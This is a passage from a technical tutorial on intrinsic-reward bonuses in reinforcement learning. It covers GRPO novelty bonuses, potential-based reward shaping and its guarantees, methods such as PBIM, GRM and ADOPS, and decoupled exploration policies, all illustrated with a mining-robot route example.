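Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, often by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The model may come to rely on a few familiar ways of reasoning, so researchers have tried adding novelty bonuses.

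*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses random coin flips to estimate how often the model has been in similar states. On each visit to a state, a separate network trains to predict a fresh list of random values, each +1 or −1. Its best prediction is the average of the lists drawn for that state, and after n visits each entry in that average has an expected square of 1/n. An output whose mean square is 0.25 therefore suggests about four visits.

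Rewarding every unusual word would encourage rambling, so Zhang and colleagues restrict the bonus in several ways. In the mathematics experiments, they keep only the 30% of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest bonuses in each answer, discard isolated spikes, and remove irrelevant material such as computer code that the model cannot run. They also cap the bonus's effect at half the size of the original advantage. A correct answer with an advantage of 1 can rise to at most 1.5, and a wrong answer at −1 can rise only to −0.5, so the bonus never makes training encourage a below-average answer. However, if every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are 0 and the cap removes the bonus when trying something new would help most.

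The bonus's weight rises over the first 10 training steps and is then scheduled to fall to a tenth of its maximum by step 200. The GRPO runs on mathematics ended at step 120, when the weight was still about 44% of its maximum. With the bonus, average accuracy across six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.5% to 42.2%. Without the filter for irrelevant material, accuracy was 38.9%, lower than with no bonus.

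If GRPO adds several rewards together before comparing answers, it can lose information about which reward each answer earned. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the last is wrong and badly formatted. With one point for correctness and one for formatting, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the correct answer gets the same advantage as the two well-formatted wrong ones. An updated survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), calls this reward collapse.

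In *GDPO* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA normalise each reward within the group, add the results, and then normalise the totals across the whole training batch. In the example, the correct answer scores 1.73 for correctness and −1 for format, a total of 0.73 before the second normalisation. The well-formatted wrong answers score −0.58 + 1 = 0.42. The correct answer now scores higher because correctness was rarer than good formatting in the group. The researchers report that this method consistently outperformed GRPO in their tests with several rewards.

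Separate normalisation can exaggerate small differences in the bonus. If three answers have a bonus of 0.50 and the fourth has 0.51, the fourth gets a normalised score of 1.73, the same score that the only correct answer got for being correct. A trivial difference in novelty can then count as much as solving the problem, unless the designer gives the bonus a smaller weight. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which applies GDPO to a model that searches for information, uses a weighted sum of the normalised advantages, so its designers still had to choose weights.

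## Bonuses that preserve the optimal policy

A designer may want a bonus that helps the agent learn but does not change what it finally does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to build one. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

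The agent therefore receives a bonus when it enters a state with a high potential and a penalty when it leaves. Suppose route 4's point of interest has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of 0. The agent enters the point on step 2 and receives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, or 1.62 after discounting. It leaves on step 3 and receives −2, or −1.62 after discounting. The two cancel, so route 4 is still worth 6.561.

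### Why the total does not depend on the route

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted total of its bonuses is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. Later potentials cancel in the same way (a telescoping sum), leaving only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) after N steps.

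If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so the optimal policies don't change. In a random environment, the identity holds for every possible sequence of states, so it also holds on average.

Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that the shift is the same for bad policies too. A near-optimal policy therefore falls short of the best by the same amount with or without the bonus.

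The cancellation also removes the reward for circling, because each visit to a point adds nothing in total. An agent like the circling bicycle would lose as much reward riding away from the goal as it had gained riding towards it.

### The potential at the end of an episode

If the episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish, and the agent's actions can affect both where and when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, one with a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no task reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, and with γ = 0.9, entering the first gives a total reward of 100 + 9 = 109 and entering the second gives 900, so the agent learns to enter the second even though it gives no task reward.

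Even with only one final state, a nonzero potential there can change the optimal policy if some routes are longer than others. Suppose the goal in the four-route example has a potential of −20. This adds 0.9³ × −20 = −14.58 to route 1 and 0.9⁵ × −20 = −11.81 to route 4. Their totals are then −6.48 and −5.25, so route 4 becomes better than route 1.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends, even if a time limit ends it. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Dropping the last bonus is not enough, because the total would then depend on the potential of the second-to-last state. Bahrpeyma warns that a potential the agent learns is not necessarily zero at the end, so the designer has to enforce the condition.

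### What the theorem says about other bonuses

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the task reward by a positive number, any change that is not potential-based "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Without knowledge of the environment, a designer therefore cannot be sure that any other bonus of this kind will preserve the optimal policy.

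Some other bonuses are still harmless in some environments. Suppose the agent receives a bonus only at route 3's point, where the interest is 0.5. At β = 1, route 3 is worth 7.29 + 0.45 = 7.74, still less than the 8.1 for routes 1 and 2, so the optimal policies are unchanged. At β = 2, route 3 is worth 8.19 and becomes the best route. Whether the bonus is safe depends on the weight and on the other routes, which a designer often does not know.

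It is easy to mistake the theorem for a much broader claim, that any bonus which depends only on the state is safe. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, make this claim about a bonus for reaching states that resemble an expert's. An appendix offers a proof, which begins by splitting the return of a policy π into two parts:

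V_total(π) = V_task(π) + V_bonus(π).

This step is correct. Malomgré and Simoens then argue that the second part cannot affect the ranking of policies, because the bonus does not depend on the action. But the agent's actions determine which states it visits, so V_bonus(π) depends on the policy. The second part cancels when comparing two policies only if both collect the same expected bonus. In the four-route example, the interest signal depends only on where the agent is, yet route 4 overtakes route 2 when β exceeds about 2.44.

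A potential also depends only on the state, which may be why people confuse potential-based bonuses with bonuses for being in a state. But when the agent leaves a state, it loses the potential-based bonus it gained on entering, whereas it would keep a bonus for being there.

The next part of the same appendix gives a counterexample in which the bonus changes the optimal policy. Six states stand in a row. The first three and the last each give a bonus of 1, and the last also gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. Malomgré and Simoens warn that the agent may move back and forth among the early states and never reach the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight from the first state to the end yields a total of about 12.6, while moving between the first two states forever yields 100.

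The paper's main text adds the condition that the bonus fades to zero. This makes the claim much more defensible, because the agent then finishes training on the task reward alone.

### How such a bonus helps the agent learn

With a potential-based bonus, the agent can learn early what it would otherwise learn much later. Ng and colleagues suggested using an estimate of the best achievable return from each state as its potential. In the four-route example, this is 8.1 at the start. After one step it is 9 on routes 1 and 2, 8.1 on route 3 and 7.29 on route 4, if the routes do not cross. The bonus for the first step is then 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 on routes 1 and 2, −0.81 on route 3 and −1.539 on route 4. Each bonus equals the route's task return minus that of the best route, and the agent receives it before it has reached the goal.

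Nobody has the exact values before training, so Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates. In one grid world, each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8, so they estimated the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* reports that such estimates sped up their agent's learning when it had to reach a series of goals.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained where the help comes from. A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the return from taking a particular action in a particular state. After each step, an algorithm called Q-learning moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the error

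r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state.

One learner receives the potential-based bonus and starts with every Q-value at 0. A second learner receives no bonus, but its Q-values start at Φ(s). When they first enter route 4's point, the first learner's error is 1.8 + 0 − 0 = 1.8, and the second's is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. When they leave, both errors are −2. Wiewiora proved that the errors stay equal as long as the learners have the same experiences, so their Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s).

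This difference is the same for every action in a state, so learners that choose actions by comparing Q-values, as most do, also behave the same way. In this setting, a potential-based bonus acts like a different set of initial Q-value estimates, which experience then corrects.

Poor initial values can slow the agent down. Wiewiora notes that when they are too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a deterministic environment, initial values that are too high keep this growth polynomial, because the agent keeps trying actions whose values it still overestimates.

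*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in a 25 × 25 grid that even a perfect potential can work badly with the wrong initial Q-values. In the four-route example with ideal potentials, a correct first step leaves a Q-value of 0 unchanged, so the action looks no better than those the agent has not tried. If all Q-values start at −0.1, a correct step raises its value towards −0.09 and a wrong step lowers its value, so the agent can recognise a good action the first time it tries one.

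Wiewiora's result applies to agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and Bahrpeyma cautions against extending it to neural networks. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential except the final one, which stays at zero, should not matter because it shifts all returns equally. But Bahrpeyma reports that it measurably improved learning in experiments with neural networks.

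### Potentials that change during training

A point's interest often falls as the agent learns, so a fixed potential may soon be out of date. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that potentials can change without affecting the optimal policies, provided each visit uses a single value. Suppose the potential of route 4's point falls from 2 to 1 while the agent is there. The program must still subtract 2 when the agent leaves. If it subtracts the new value of 1, the agent keeps 1.62 − 0.81 = 0.81 from the visit, and it can make a similar gain whenever the potential falls during a visit.

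This mistake is easy to make with a replay buffer. Bahrpeyma points out that the cancellation fails if a program updates the arrival potential in a stored step but keeps the old departure potential. Recalculating both with the current potential restores the correct form, but the learner's rewards then change whenever the potential does.

Devlin and Kudenko also showed that a changing potential is not equivalent to any choice of initial values, because initial values cannot reflect later changes to the potential. A changing potential can therefore influence exploration throughout training.

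### Converting an arbitrary bonus

Most intrinsic rewards are not differences between potentials. A novelty bonus, for example, rewards the agent for reaching an unfamiliar place but subtracts nothing when the agent leaves. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes an early attempt by Harutyunyan and colleagues, in 2015, to convert arbitrary bonuses into potential-based ones. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this conversion protected only the first action in an episode.

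Behboudian and colleagues proposed PIES (policy-invariant explicit shaping) in its place. PIES multiplies the bonus's expected return by a number ζ that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, reaching 0 after C episodes. From then on the agent trains on R alone, so PIES preserves the optimal policies.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced PBIM (potential-based intrinsic motivation), which lets the agent keep its bonuses until the last step of the episode and then takes them all back. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the original bonuses and the episode has N steps, the bonus on the last step is

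−(F₁ + γF₂ + … + γᴺ⁻²F_{N−1}) / γᴺ⁻¹.

Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 1 at route 4's point on step 2, worth 0.9 after discounting. On step 5 it must repay 0.9/0.9⁴ ≈ 1.37, which has the same discounted value. A normalised version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus from each step before the last, which reduces the agent's incentive to put off repayment by prolonging the episode.

PBIM works only if episodes end and the bonus at each step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. The second condition rules out most bonuses based on empowerment.

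GRM (generalised reward matching), from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, allows earlier repayment. The agent can repay each bonus in one or more instalments, as long as it has repaid everything by the end of the episode. If m is the fraction of step i's bonus that falls due on step t, the new bonus on step t is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m Fᵢ / γᵗ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs over all steps i up to t. In the simplest version, the agent repays each bonus in full after a delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 1, a bonus of 1.8 at route 4's point leads to a repayment of 1.8/0.9 = 2 on the next step. These are the same two numbers that a potential of 2 gave.

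The later the penalty that cancels a bonus arrives, the larger it must be. After a delay of D steps, it must be 1/γᴰ times the original bonus for the discounted amounts to match. At γ = 0.99, this factor is about 1.01 after one step, 2.7 after 100 steps and 23,000 after 1,000 steps. A bonus of 0.01 at the start of a 1,000-step episode therefore requires a penalty of about 230 at the end. The discounted amounts cancel, but the learning algorithm still has to handle a reward of −230 on a single step, which can easily overwhelm everything else it is learning.

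### Correcting only the bonuses that change the ranking

Taking back every bonus also removes harmless ones, so *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* introduced ADOPS, which adjusts a bonus only when it would make a worse action look as good as a better one or make equally good actions look unequal.

ADOPS needs separate critics for the task reward and the bonus. V_task and V_bonus are the returns that the agent's current policy expects from the present state. Q_task is the expected task return if the agent takes the action in question first, F is the original bonus for that action, and V_bonus(s′) is the bonus return expected from the next state. The gap between the policy's combined return and the action's combined return is

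G = (V_task + V_bonus) − (Q_task + F + γV_bonus(s′)).

ADOPS then adds a correction to F:

- If the action is worse for the task than the current policy (Q_task < V_task), the correction is the smaller of 0 and G − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number. This pushes the action's combined return just below the policy's if it was not there already.
- Otherwise, the correction is the larger of 0 and G. This raises the action's combined return to the policy's if it was lower.

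Suppose the agent currently takes route 2, can collect each point's interest once per episode, and trains with β = 3.

| Route | Task return | Return with bonus | Correction | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | +0.81 | 8.91 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 8.91 | 0 | 8.91 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 8.64 | 0 | 8.64 |
| 4 | 6.561 | 9.261 | slightly below −0.351 | slightly below 8.91 |

Route 3 keeps its whole bonus because the bonus was too small to make it the best route. Route 4 loses only as much of its bonus as needed to preserve the optimal policy, and routes 1 and 2 tie again.

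ADOPS does not require episodes to end, and it allows the bonus to depend on later actions. But its proof uses the true values of V and Q, while a real agent has only its critics' estimates. The result extends to these estimates if they are assumed to converge with limited error.

The proof also assumes that training ends only in a stable policy. Suppose the agent currently takes route 4, so ADOPS uses route 4 as its standard. Route 2 is better for the task, but its return with the bonus is lower, so ADOPS raises that return from 8.91 to 9.261. The two routes now tie, and the agent has no reason to switch. But if it does switch, the standard changes and route 4 becomes worse than route 2. The researchers call a policy such as route 4 unstable and argue that any competent algorithm will explore enough to leave it. This is plausible, but an agent that has almost stopped exploring could remain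 on route 4.

ADOPS can also weaken the bonus early in training, when the agent needs it to explore. If the agent has never received a task reward, its task critic may estimate 0 for every action. ADOPS then treats every action as good enough for the task and raises the less novel ones to the policy's average. A variant called ADOPES multiplies the correction by a number that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the agent starts with the original bonus.

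### A comparison on Montezuma's Revenge

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* compared all these methods on Montezuma's Revenge. Every agent used PPO and the RND novelty bonus. The baseline, which received the bonus in its original form, had 20 runs. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Method | Runs | Final task return compared with the plain bonus |
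|---|---|---|
| PBIM, both versions | 1 each | No task reward at all |
| GRM, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, not normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, with no significant difference reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

PBIM failed because of its repayments. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, so at γ = 0.99 the repayment factor could exceed 10¹⁹, and the researchers observed rewards of about that size. Both agents quickly settled on standing still. PBIM had worked in small grid worlds, where the longest episode was 640 steps. GRM used a delay of one step, which had done best when each delay was tried in a single run, but it still performed worse than the plain bonus.

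PIES did well at first. Its bonus was due to reach zero halfway through training, when its guarantee would take effect, but as that point approached, its score fell rapidly and never recovered. PIES may have done well early simply because a falling ζ gives the bonus a smaller weight. The researchers suspect that the usual weight of 1 was too high, and this is supported by a version of ADOPES that started with half the usual bonus and learned faster than the other methods.

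The evidence that ADOPS and ADOPES beat PIES is strong (p < 0.0001), but the evidence that ADOPES beats the plain bonus is much weaker. The researchers tested three versions of their method against the same baseline, and a standard correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. The comparison also covers only one game and one kind of bonus.

### Potentials based on what the agent has learned

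A potential can also depend on everything the agent has experienced so far. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell treat learning as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its state includes the agent's current position and full history h, and an optimal policy for this process is an optimal way to learn.

They divide the value of such a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward the agent could expect from its position if it had learned nothing. The value of information is how much more reward it can expect because of what it has learned. Exploring an empty part of a maze gives no reward, but it has value of information because it leaves less of the maze to search. On this account, a bonus helps when it corrects the agent's mistaken estimate of either part, and misleads the agent when it rises but neither part does.

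The potential-based bonus becomes γφ(h) − φ(h⁻), where h is the agent's history and h⁻ is the history one step earlier. For example, φ could be the number of different places the agent has visited. With γ = 0.99, finding a tenth place gives a bonus of 0.99 × 10 − 9 = 0.9, while returning to a known place gives 0.99 × 9 − 9 = −0.09. The count carries over from one episode to the next, so the agent does not lose all its bonuses at the end of each episode, as it does with PBIM.

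Lidayan and colleagues prove separate results for two kinds of training. In meta-reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to learn across many tasks, a bonus of this form never changes which learning algorithms are optimal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the guarantee also requires a potential that has an upper limit and never decreases. Such a potential eventually levels off, as the count of visited places does when no new places remain. The bonus then adds almost the same amount to every fixed-length episode, whatever the agent does. Bahrpeyma describes the guarantee for ordinary reinforcement learning as approximate, meaning that for any tolerance, there is a point in training after which the agent's task return is within that tolerance of the best.

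### Why the bonus cannot provide a lasting motive

All these methods aim to leave a fully trained agent with a policy that is optimal for R, so the agent will not take route 3 or route 4, however much the designer values the readings there. Raising the weight does not change this. If route 4's point had a potential of 2,000 instead of 2, the agent would gain 1,620 on entering and lose 1,620 on leaving, so route 4 would still be worth 6.561.

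A potential-based bonus does not favour route 2 over route 1, because both routes still have the same total reward whatever potential the designer gives to route 2's point. PBIM and GRM also subtract all the bonus they add, PIES ends with no bonus, and ADOPS is designed to raise route 1's total to match route 2's.

If the bonus leads an agent to find route 2 first, the agent may keep using it. But if its policy later drifts to route 1, the bonus does nothing to bring it back.

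A designer who only wants to break the tie can accept a weaker guarantee, that every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal for R. Some policies that are optimal for R may then stop being optimal once the bonus is added. In the example, an ordinary weighted bonus meets this condition if β stays below about 2.44, or below about 1.81 if the agent can circle route 4's point. But calculating these limits requires knowing the return of every route in advance, and the designer of a real mining robot does not know these returns.

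## Collecting data with a separate exploration policy

A designer who wants unusual behaviour only during training can train two policies. The exploration policy trains on the task reward R plus a bonus and gathers the data. The task policy learns from the same data using only R, and is the one the designer deploys. The bonus can be large and doesn't have to preserve the optimal policy, because the task policy isn't trained on it.

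### How Decoupled Reinforcement Learning works

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, introduced a simple version called DeRL. Training repeats four steps:

1. The exploration policy chooses an action and the agent takes it.
2. The exploration policy updates to maximise the expected discounted sum of R + β × bonus.
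3. The program stores the state, the action, the task reward and the next state, but not the bonus.
4. The task policy updates on the stored steps to maximise the expected discounted sum of R alone.

The task policy has to learn from actions that another policy chose, so it needs an off-policy method. One version, DeDQN, uses DQN with a replay buffer. DQN's updates use the estimated value of the best next action, whichever action the explorer took next.

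Another version, DeA2C, uses A2C (advantage actor-critic), which is normally on-policy. It corrects for the difference between the policies by multiplying each update by an importance weight,

ρ = π_task(a|s) / π_explore(a|s),

where each π is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. If the task policy would take an action with probability 0.6 and the explorer takes it with probability 0.2, each occurrence counts three times. The weight does not correct for how often the explorer reached the state in the first place.

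### The deployed policy takes a short route

In the four-route example with β = 3, a fully trained explorer takes route 4. The task policy learns only from the stored task rewards, so if the data cover all four routes, it chooses route 1 or route 2. Raising β to 300 would make route 4 worth 276.561 to the explorer but would not change the task policy's choice.

The second policy avoids the 1.539 loss of task return that comes with a single policy, but the robot stops visiting route 4's point once the designer deploys the task policy. The safety model therefore gets readings during training but almost none afterwards. The task policy may choose route 2, but nothing in its training favours that choice.

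### Sensitivity to the weight and decay of the bonus

A single policy is sensitive to β, and Schäfer and colleagues tested whether a second policy helps. They used two small environments:

- In DeepSea, the agent moves down a 10 × 10 grid and must go right at every step to reach the goal. The best score is 0.99.
- In Hallway, the goal is ten cells to the right, with ten empty cells beyond it. An agent that reaches the goal and waits there scores 1.8, while one that reaches it and then steps back and forth scores 0.85.

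The bonus was the visit-count signal, 1/√N. Schäfer and colleagues varied how fast it fades by changing how much each visit adds to N. An increment of 0.01 makes the bonus last far longer than usual, and an increment of 100 nearly removes it after one visit. The table compares A2C trained on the combined reward with DeA2C. Each figure is an average over five runs and 100 tests spread through training, so it reflects learning speed as well as the final policy.

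| Setting | DeepSea, A2C | DeepSea, DeA2C | Hallway, A2C | Hallway, DeA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Weight 1, increment 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Weight 10 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Weight 100 | 0.17 | 0.58 | −0.09 | 0.80 |
| Increment 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.84 |
| Increment 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.68 | −0.11 | 0.83 |
| Increment 10 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
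| Increment 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The second policy helps a great deal when the bonus is too large or lasts too long. A single policy keeps optimizing for such a bonus, but DeRL's task policy can still learn from the data the exploration policy collects.

When the bonus is too small or fades too quickly, the second policy doesn't help, and in Hallway DeA2C does worse than A2C, averaging 0.17 against 0.67. DeA2C's explorer trains in the same way as the single A2C agent, so the gap probably comes from learning from another policy's data. But with only five runs, one more run that fails to reach the goal would lower the Hallway average by about 0.17.

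DeRL is more robust than A2C but does not generally score higher when the bonus has a suitable weight. At the usual weight of 1, DeA2C beat A2C with the same bonus on four of the eleven DeepSea and Hallway tasks. But Schäfer and colleagues report that on some of the harder tasks, DeRL reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single-policy method.

### Errors where the explorer rarely goes

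Suppose that late in training the explorer takes route 4 in 97% of episodes and each of the other routes in 1%. If the task policy would take route 1 with probability 0.9, the importance weight for route 1's first step is 0.9/0.01 = 90. In a real mine, where trips along the same route turn out differently, one unlucky trip with a weight of 90 could undo much of what the task policy has learned. The explorer also has a 13% chance of taking neither of the three-step routes in 100 episodes.

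Schäfer and colleagues saw this kind of instability on a larger DeepSea grid, where some sharp drops in the task policy's return coincided with swings in the importance weights. Capping the weights did not solve the problem. A cap makes updates steadier but also reduces the influence of the rare steps the task policy most needs to learn from.

DeDQN has no importance weights, but its estimates for actions the explorer has not tried are guesses. If it estimates that an unexplored tunnel is worth 9, the task policy will prefer that tunnel to route 1. An agent that gathered its own data would soon enter the tunnel and correct the estimate, but here the mistake lasts until the explorer happens to go there. DeDQN did best of all the methods in DeepSea, but in Hallway its average with the count bonus did not exceed 0.17 at any bonus weight.

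One remedy is to penalise differences between the two policies. Schäfer and colleagues did this using the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, which is 0 when the policies are identical. The penalty made returns less variable, but its effect on robustness was small and mixed. It raised DeA2C's average from 0.67 to 0.83 in Hallway at a weight of 4, but lowered it from 0.93 to 0.74 in DeepSea at a weight of 10. Keeping the task policy close to the exploration policy also makes it more sensitive to a bonus that is too large.

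*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) instead changes how the agent chooses actions while it gathers data. The method, DEEP, trains the explorer on the bonus alone and multiplies its action probabilities by the task policy's. Suppose the task policy gives the four routes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05, and the explorer gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The products, rescaled to add up to 1, are about 0.30, 0.48, 0.06 and 0.15. The agent still tries route 4, but most of its data come from routes 1 and 2, which the task policy is most likely to take.

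Whitney and colleagues compared DEEP with SAC on four simulated control tasks and a harder version of each with rare rewards. DEEP never did worse than SAC and learned much faster on the harder versions. Adding the bonus to a single policy's reward made SAC worse on four of the eight tasks. DEEP was slower than SAC in a separate test with a tiny goal near the starting point, because random movements found the goal sooner than a systematic search for new places.

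### Letting the task policy take over

The task policy can also start gathering its own data once it knows enough. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) used this approach in a small real-time strategy game. An auxiliary agent learned from a reward with many hand-designed bonuses, while the main agent learned only from the sparse task reward. At first, the auxiliary agent chose 95% of the actions. After a set period, its share fell steadily, in most versions to zero. Both agents learned from all the data, using a clipped importance weight like the one in PPO.

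In one task, the reward was 1 for each combat unit the agent produced. An agent trained on this reward alone scored 0.00, and one trained on the hand-made bonuses scored 9.57. With a short period of guidance, the main agent scored 9.48 if it skipped updates on data that contained no task reward, but only 2.95 if it trained on that data too. In a harder task, defeating a random opponent, a short period of guidance failed and a long one gave the best result.

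Long guidance had a drawback in the combat-unit task. The agent trained on the bonuses harvested every resource before it produced any units. After long guidance, the main agent did the same, even though it had never received a bonus for harvesting. After short guidance, it learned to harvest and produce units at the same time, and typically had three units by time step 890, compared with 1,410 after long guidance. So the explorer can bias the task policy through the data it collects, even when the task policy receives exactly R.

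### Families of policies with different weights

Two agents from 2020 used many policies instead of two. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) trained 32 policies in one neural network, with bonus weights from 0 to 0.3. The policy with weight 0 pursues only the task reward, and the agent is evaluated by that policy's score. By default, each policy learned only from its own data. Sharing data between policies slightly lowered scores on games that are hard to explore, so the exploring policies helped mainly by training the shared network.

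The zero-weight policy mattered most when the bonus conflicted with the game's reward. On Pong, a single policy with a weight of 0.3 scored −9.4, while the zero-weight policy scored 19.6, close to the 21.0 of R2D2, the agent that Never Give Up builds on. But sharing a network also caused some interference. The zero-weight policy scored 533 on Breakout, compared with 838 for R2D2, and 68,700 on Beam Rider, compared with 188,200. On Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory policy outscored the zero-weight policy, which had not learned the long sequences of moves that the exploratory policy had found.

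*Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) reduced this interference by estimating task returns and bonus returns with separate networks. It also added a controller that chooses the policy for each episode based on each policy's recent task scores. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari benchmark.

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of play to do so, or about 41 years at 60 frames a second. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, cut this to 390 million frames, or about 75 days. Among several changes, their agent trains every policy on every other policy's data. Agent57's correction for data from other policies discards too much of it, but using no correction makes performance worse. They therefore designed a milder correction that keeps data from actions almost as good as the best.

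### Work from 2026

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) replaces the exploration policy with a tree search guided by uncertainty, then trains a policy on the trajectories the search finds. Mhammedi and Cohan report that the search explores about ten times more efficiently than standard agents with intrinsic rewards, and that the resulting policies beat earlier methods by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge and two other Atari games that are hard to explore. However, a tree search usually has to return to earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but slow or impossible in a physical setting such as a mine.

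*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) keeps several exploration policies, each with its own intrinsic reward, but changes how the task policy learns from them. Each explorer has one critic for its intrinsic reward and another for the task reward. The algorithm computes the gradient of each explorer's task return and passes it back to update the task policy. Because the task critics evaluate the explorers, they don't have to estimate the return of a policy that gathered none of the data.

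### When to use a separate explorer

This design suits someone who wants better exploration, has an off-policy learner and can collect the extra experience. An explorer that spends 1,000 episodes on route 4 takes 5,000 steps, compared with 3,000 on route 1. The extra steps only take computing time in a simulator, but in a working mine the explorer also loses 1,539 in discounted task return compared with 1,000 episodes on route 1.

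The design also works well when a designer needs data for another model for a limited period. The explorer can gather temperature readings while the task policy learns to dig, as long as some trips also follow the short routes. If the safety model needs new readings later, the designer can keep the explorer and send it out occasionally. Using route 4 for one trip in ten gives an average task return of 7.95, or 98% of the best.

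A task policy trained on R alone is the wrong one to deploy if every trip should serve the second objective. A separate explorer is also a poor choice when actions can do lasting harm during training. A novelty bonus can draw an agent towards danger, as when it drew one towards the moving skull in Montezuma's Revenge. An explorer could drive a real robot into a collapsing tunnel, and the damage would remain even if the task policy were safe.

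## Steering the agent by choosing among its skills

A designer can also have the agent learn several ways of doing its task and then choose among them to serve the second objective. Bhagat and colleagues do this with External Model Motivated Agents (EMMA). EMMA trains a skill-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes a skill label as an extra input and behaves differently for each label. Before every episode, a short program picks a label, and the interest signal influences only this choice. An EMMA agent can keep visiting points of interest for as long as the program keeps choosing skills, whereas a separate exploration policy stops serving the second objective once the designer deploys the task policy.

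### The external model and its interest field

In EMMA, the second objective is to improve an external model, such as the mining robot's safety model. The external model learns from the agent's observations but isn't used to choose the agent's actions.

An interest field assigns each observation o a number f(o) that represents how useful o would be to the external model. Bhagat and colleagues require a value for every possible observation, wherever the agent is, so that the program can compare distant places. Prediction error doesn't meet this requirement because it can't be calculated without the true outcome.

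Their own field is dropout disagreement. Dropout switches off a random selection of a neural network's units, and repeating the prediction with different selections shows how firmly the network holds it:

f(o) = Var[M(o, d₁), M(o, d₂), …, M(o, d_N)]

Here M is the external model and each d is one random selection. In the experiments, each unit had a 50% chance of being switched off and N was 30. If half the runs predict that a key is 3 squares away and half predict 14, the variance is 5.5² = 30.25, and if all of them predict about 3, it is close to 0. The method needs only one network, so it takes less computation than training an ensemble.

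The rest of EMMA works with any other field. For example, Bhagat and colleagues suggest scoring places by how long ago the agent last saw them, which would produce something like a patrol.

### Learning skills that a classifier can tell apart

The skills come from DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, designed for learning without any task reward. A classifier q(z|s) learns to estimate which skill z the agent is using from the state s. The agent's reward is

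log q(z|s) − log p(z),

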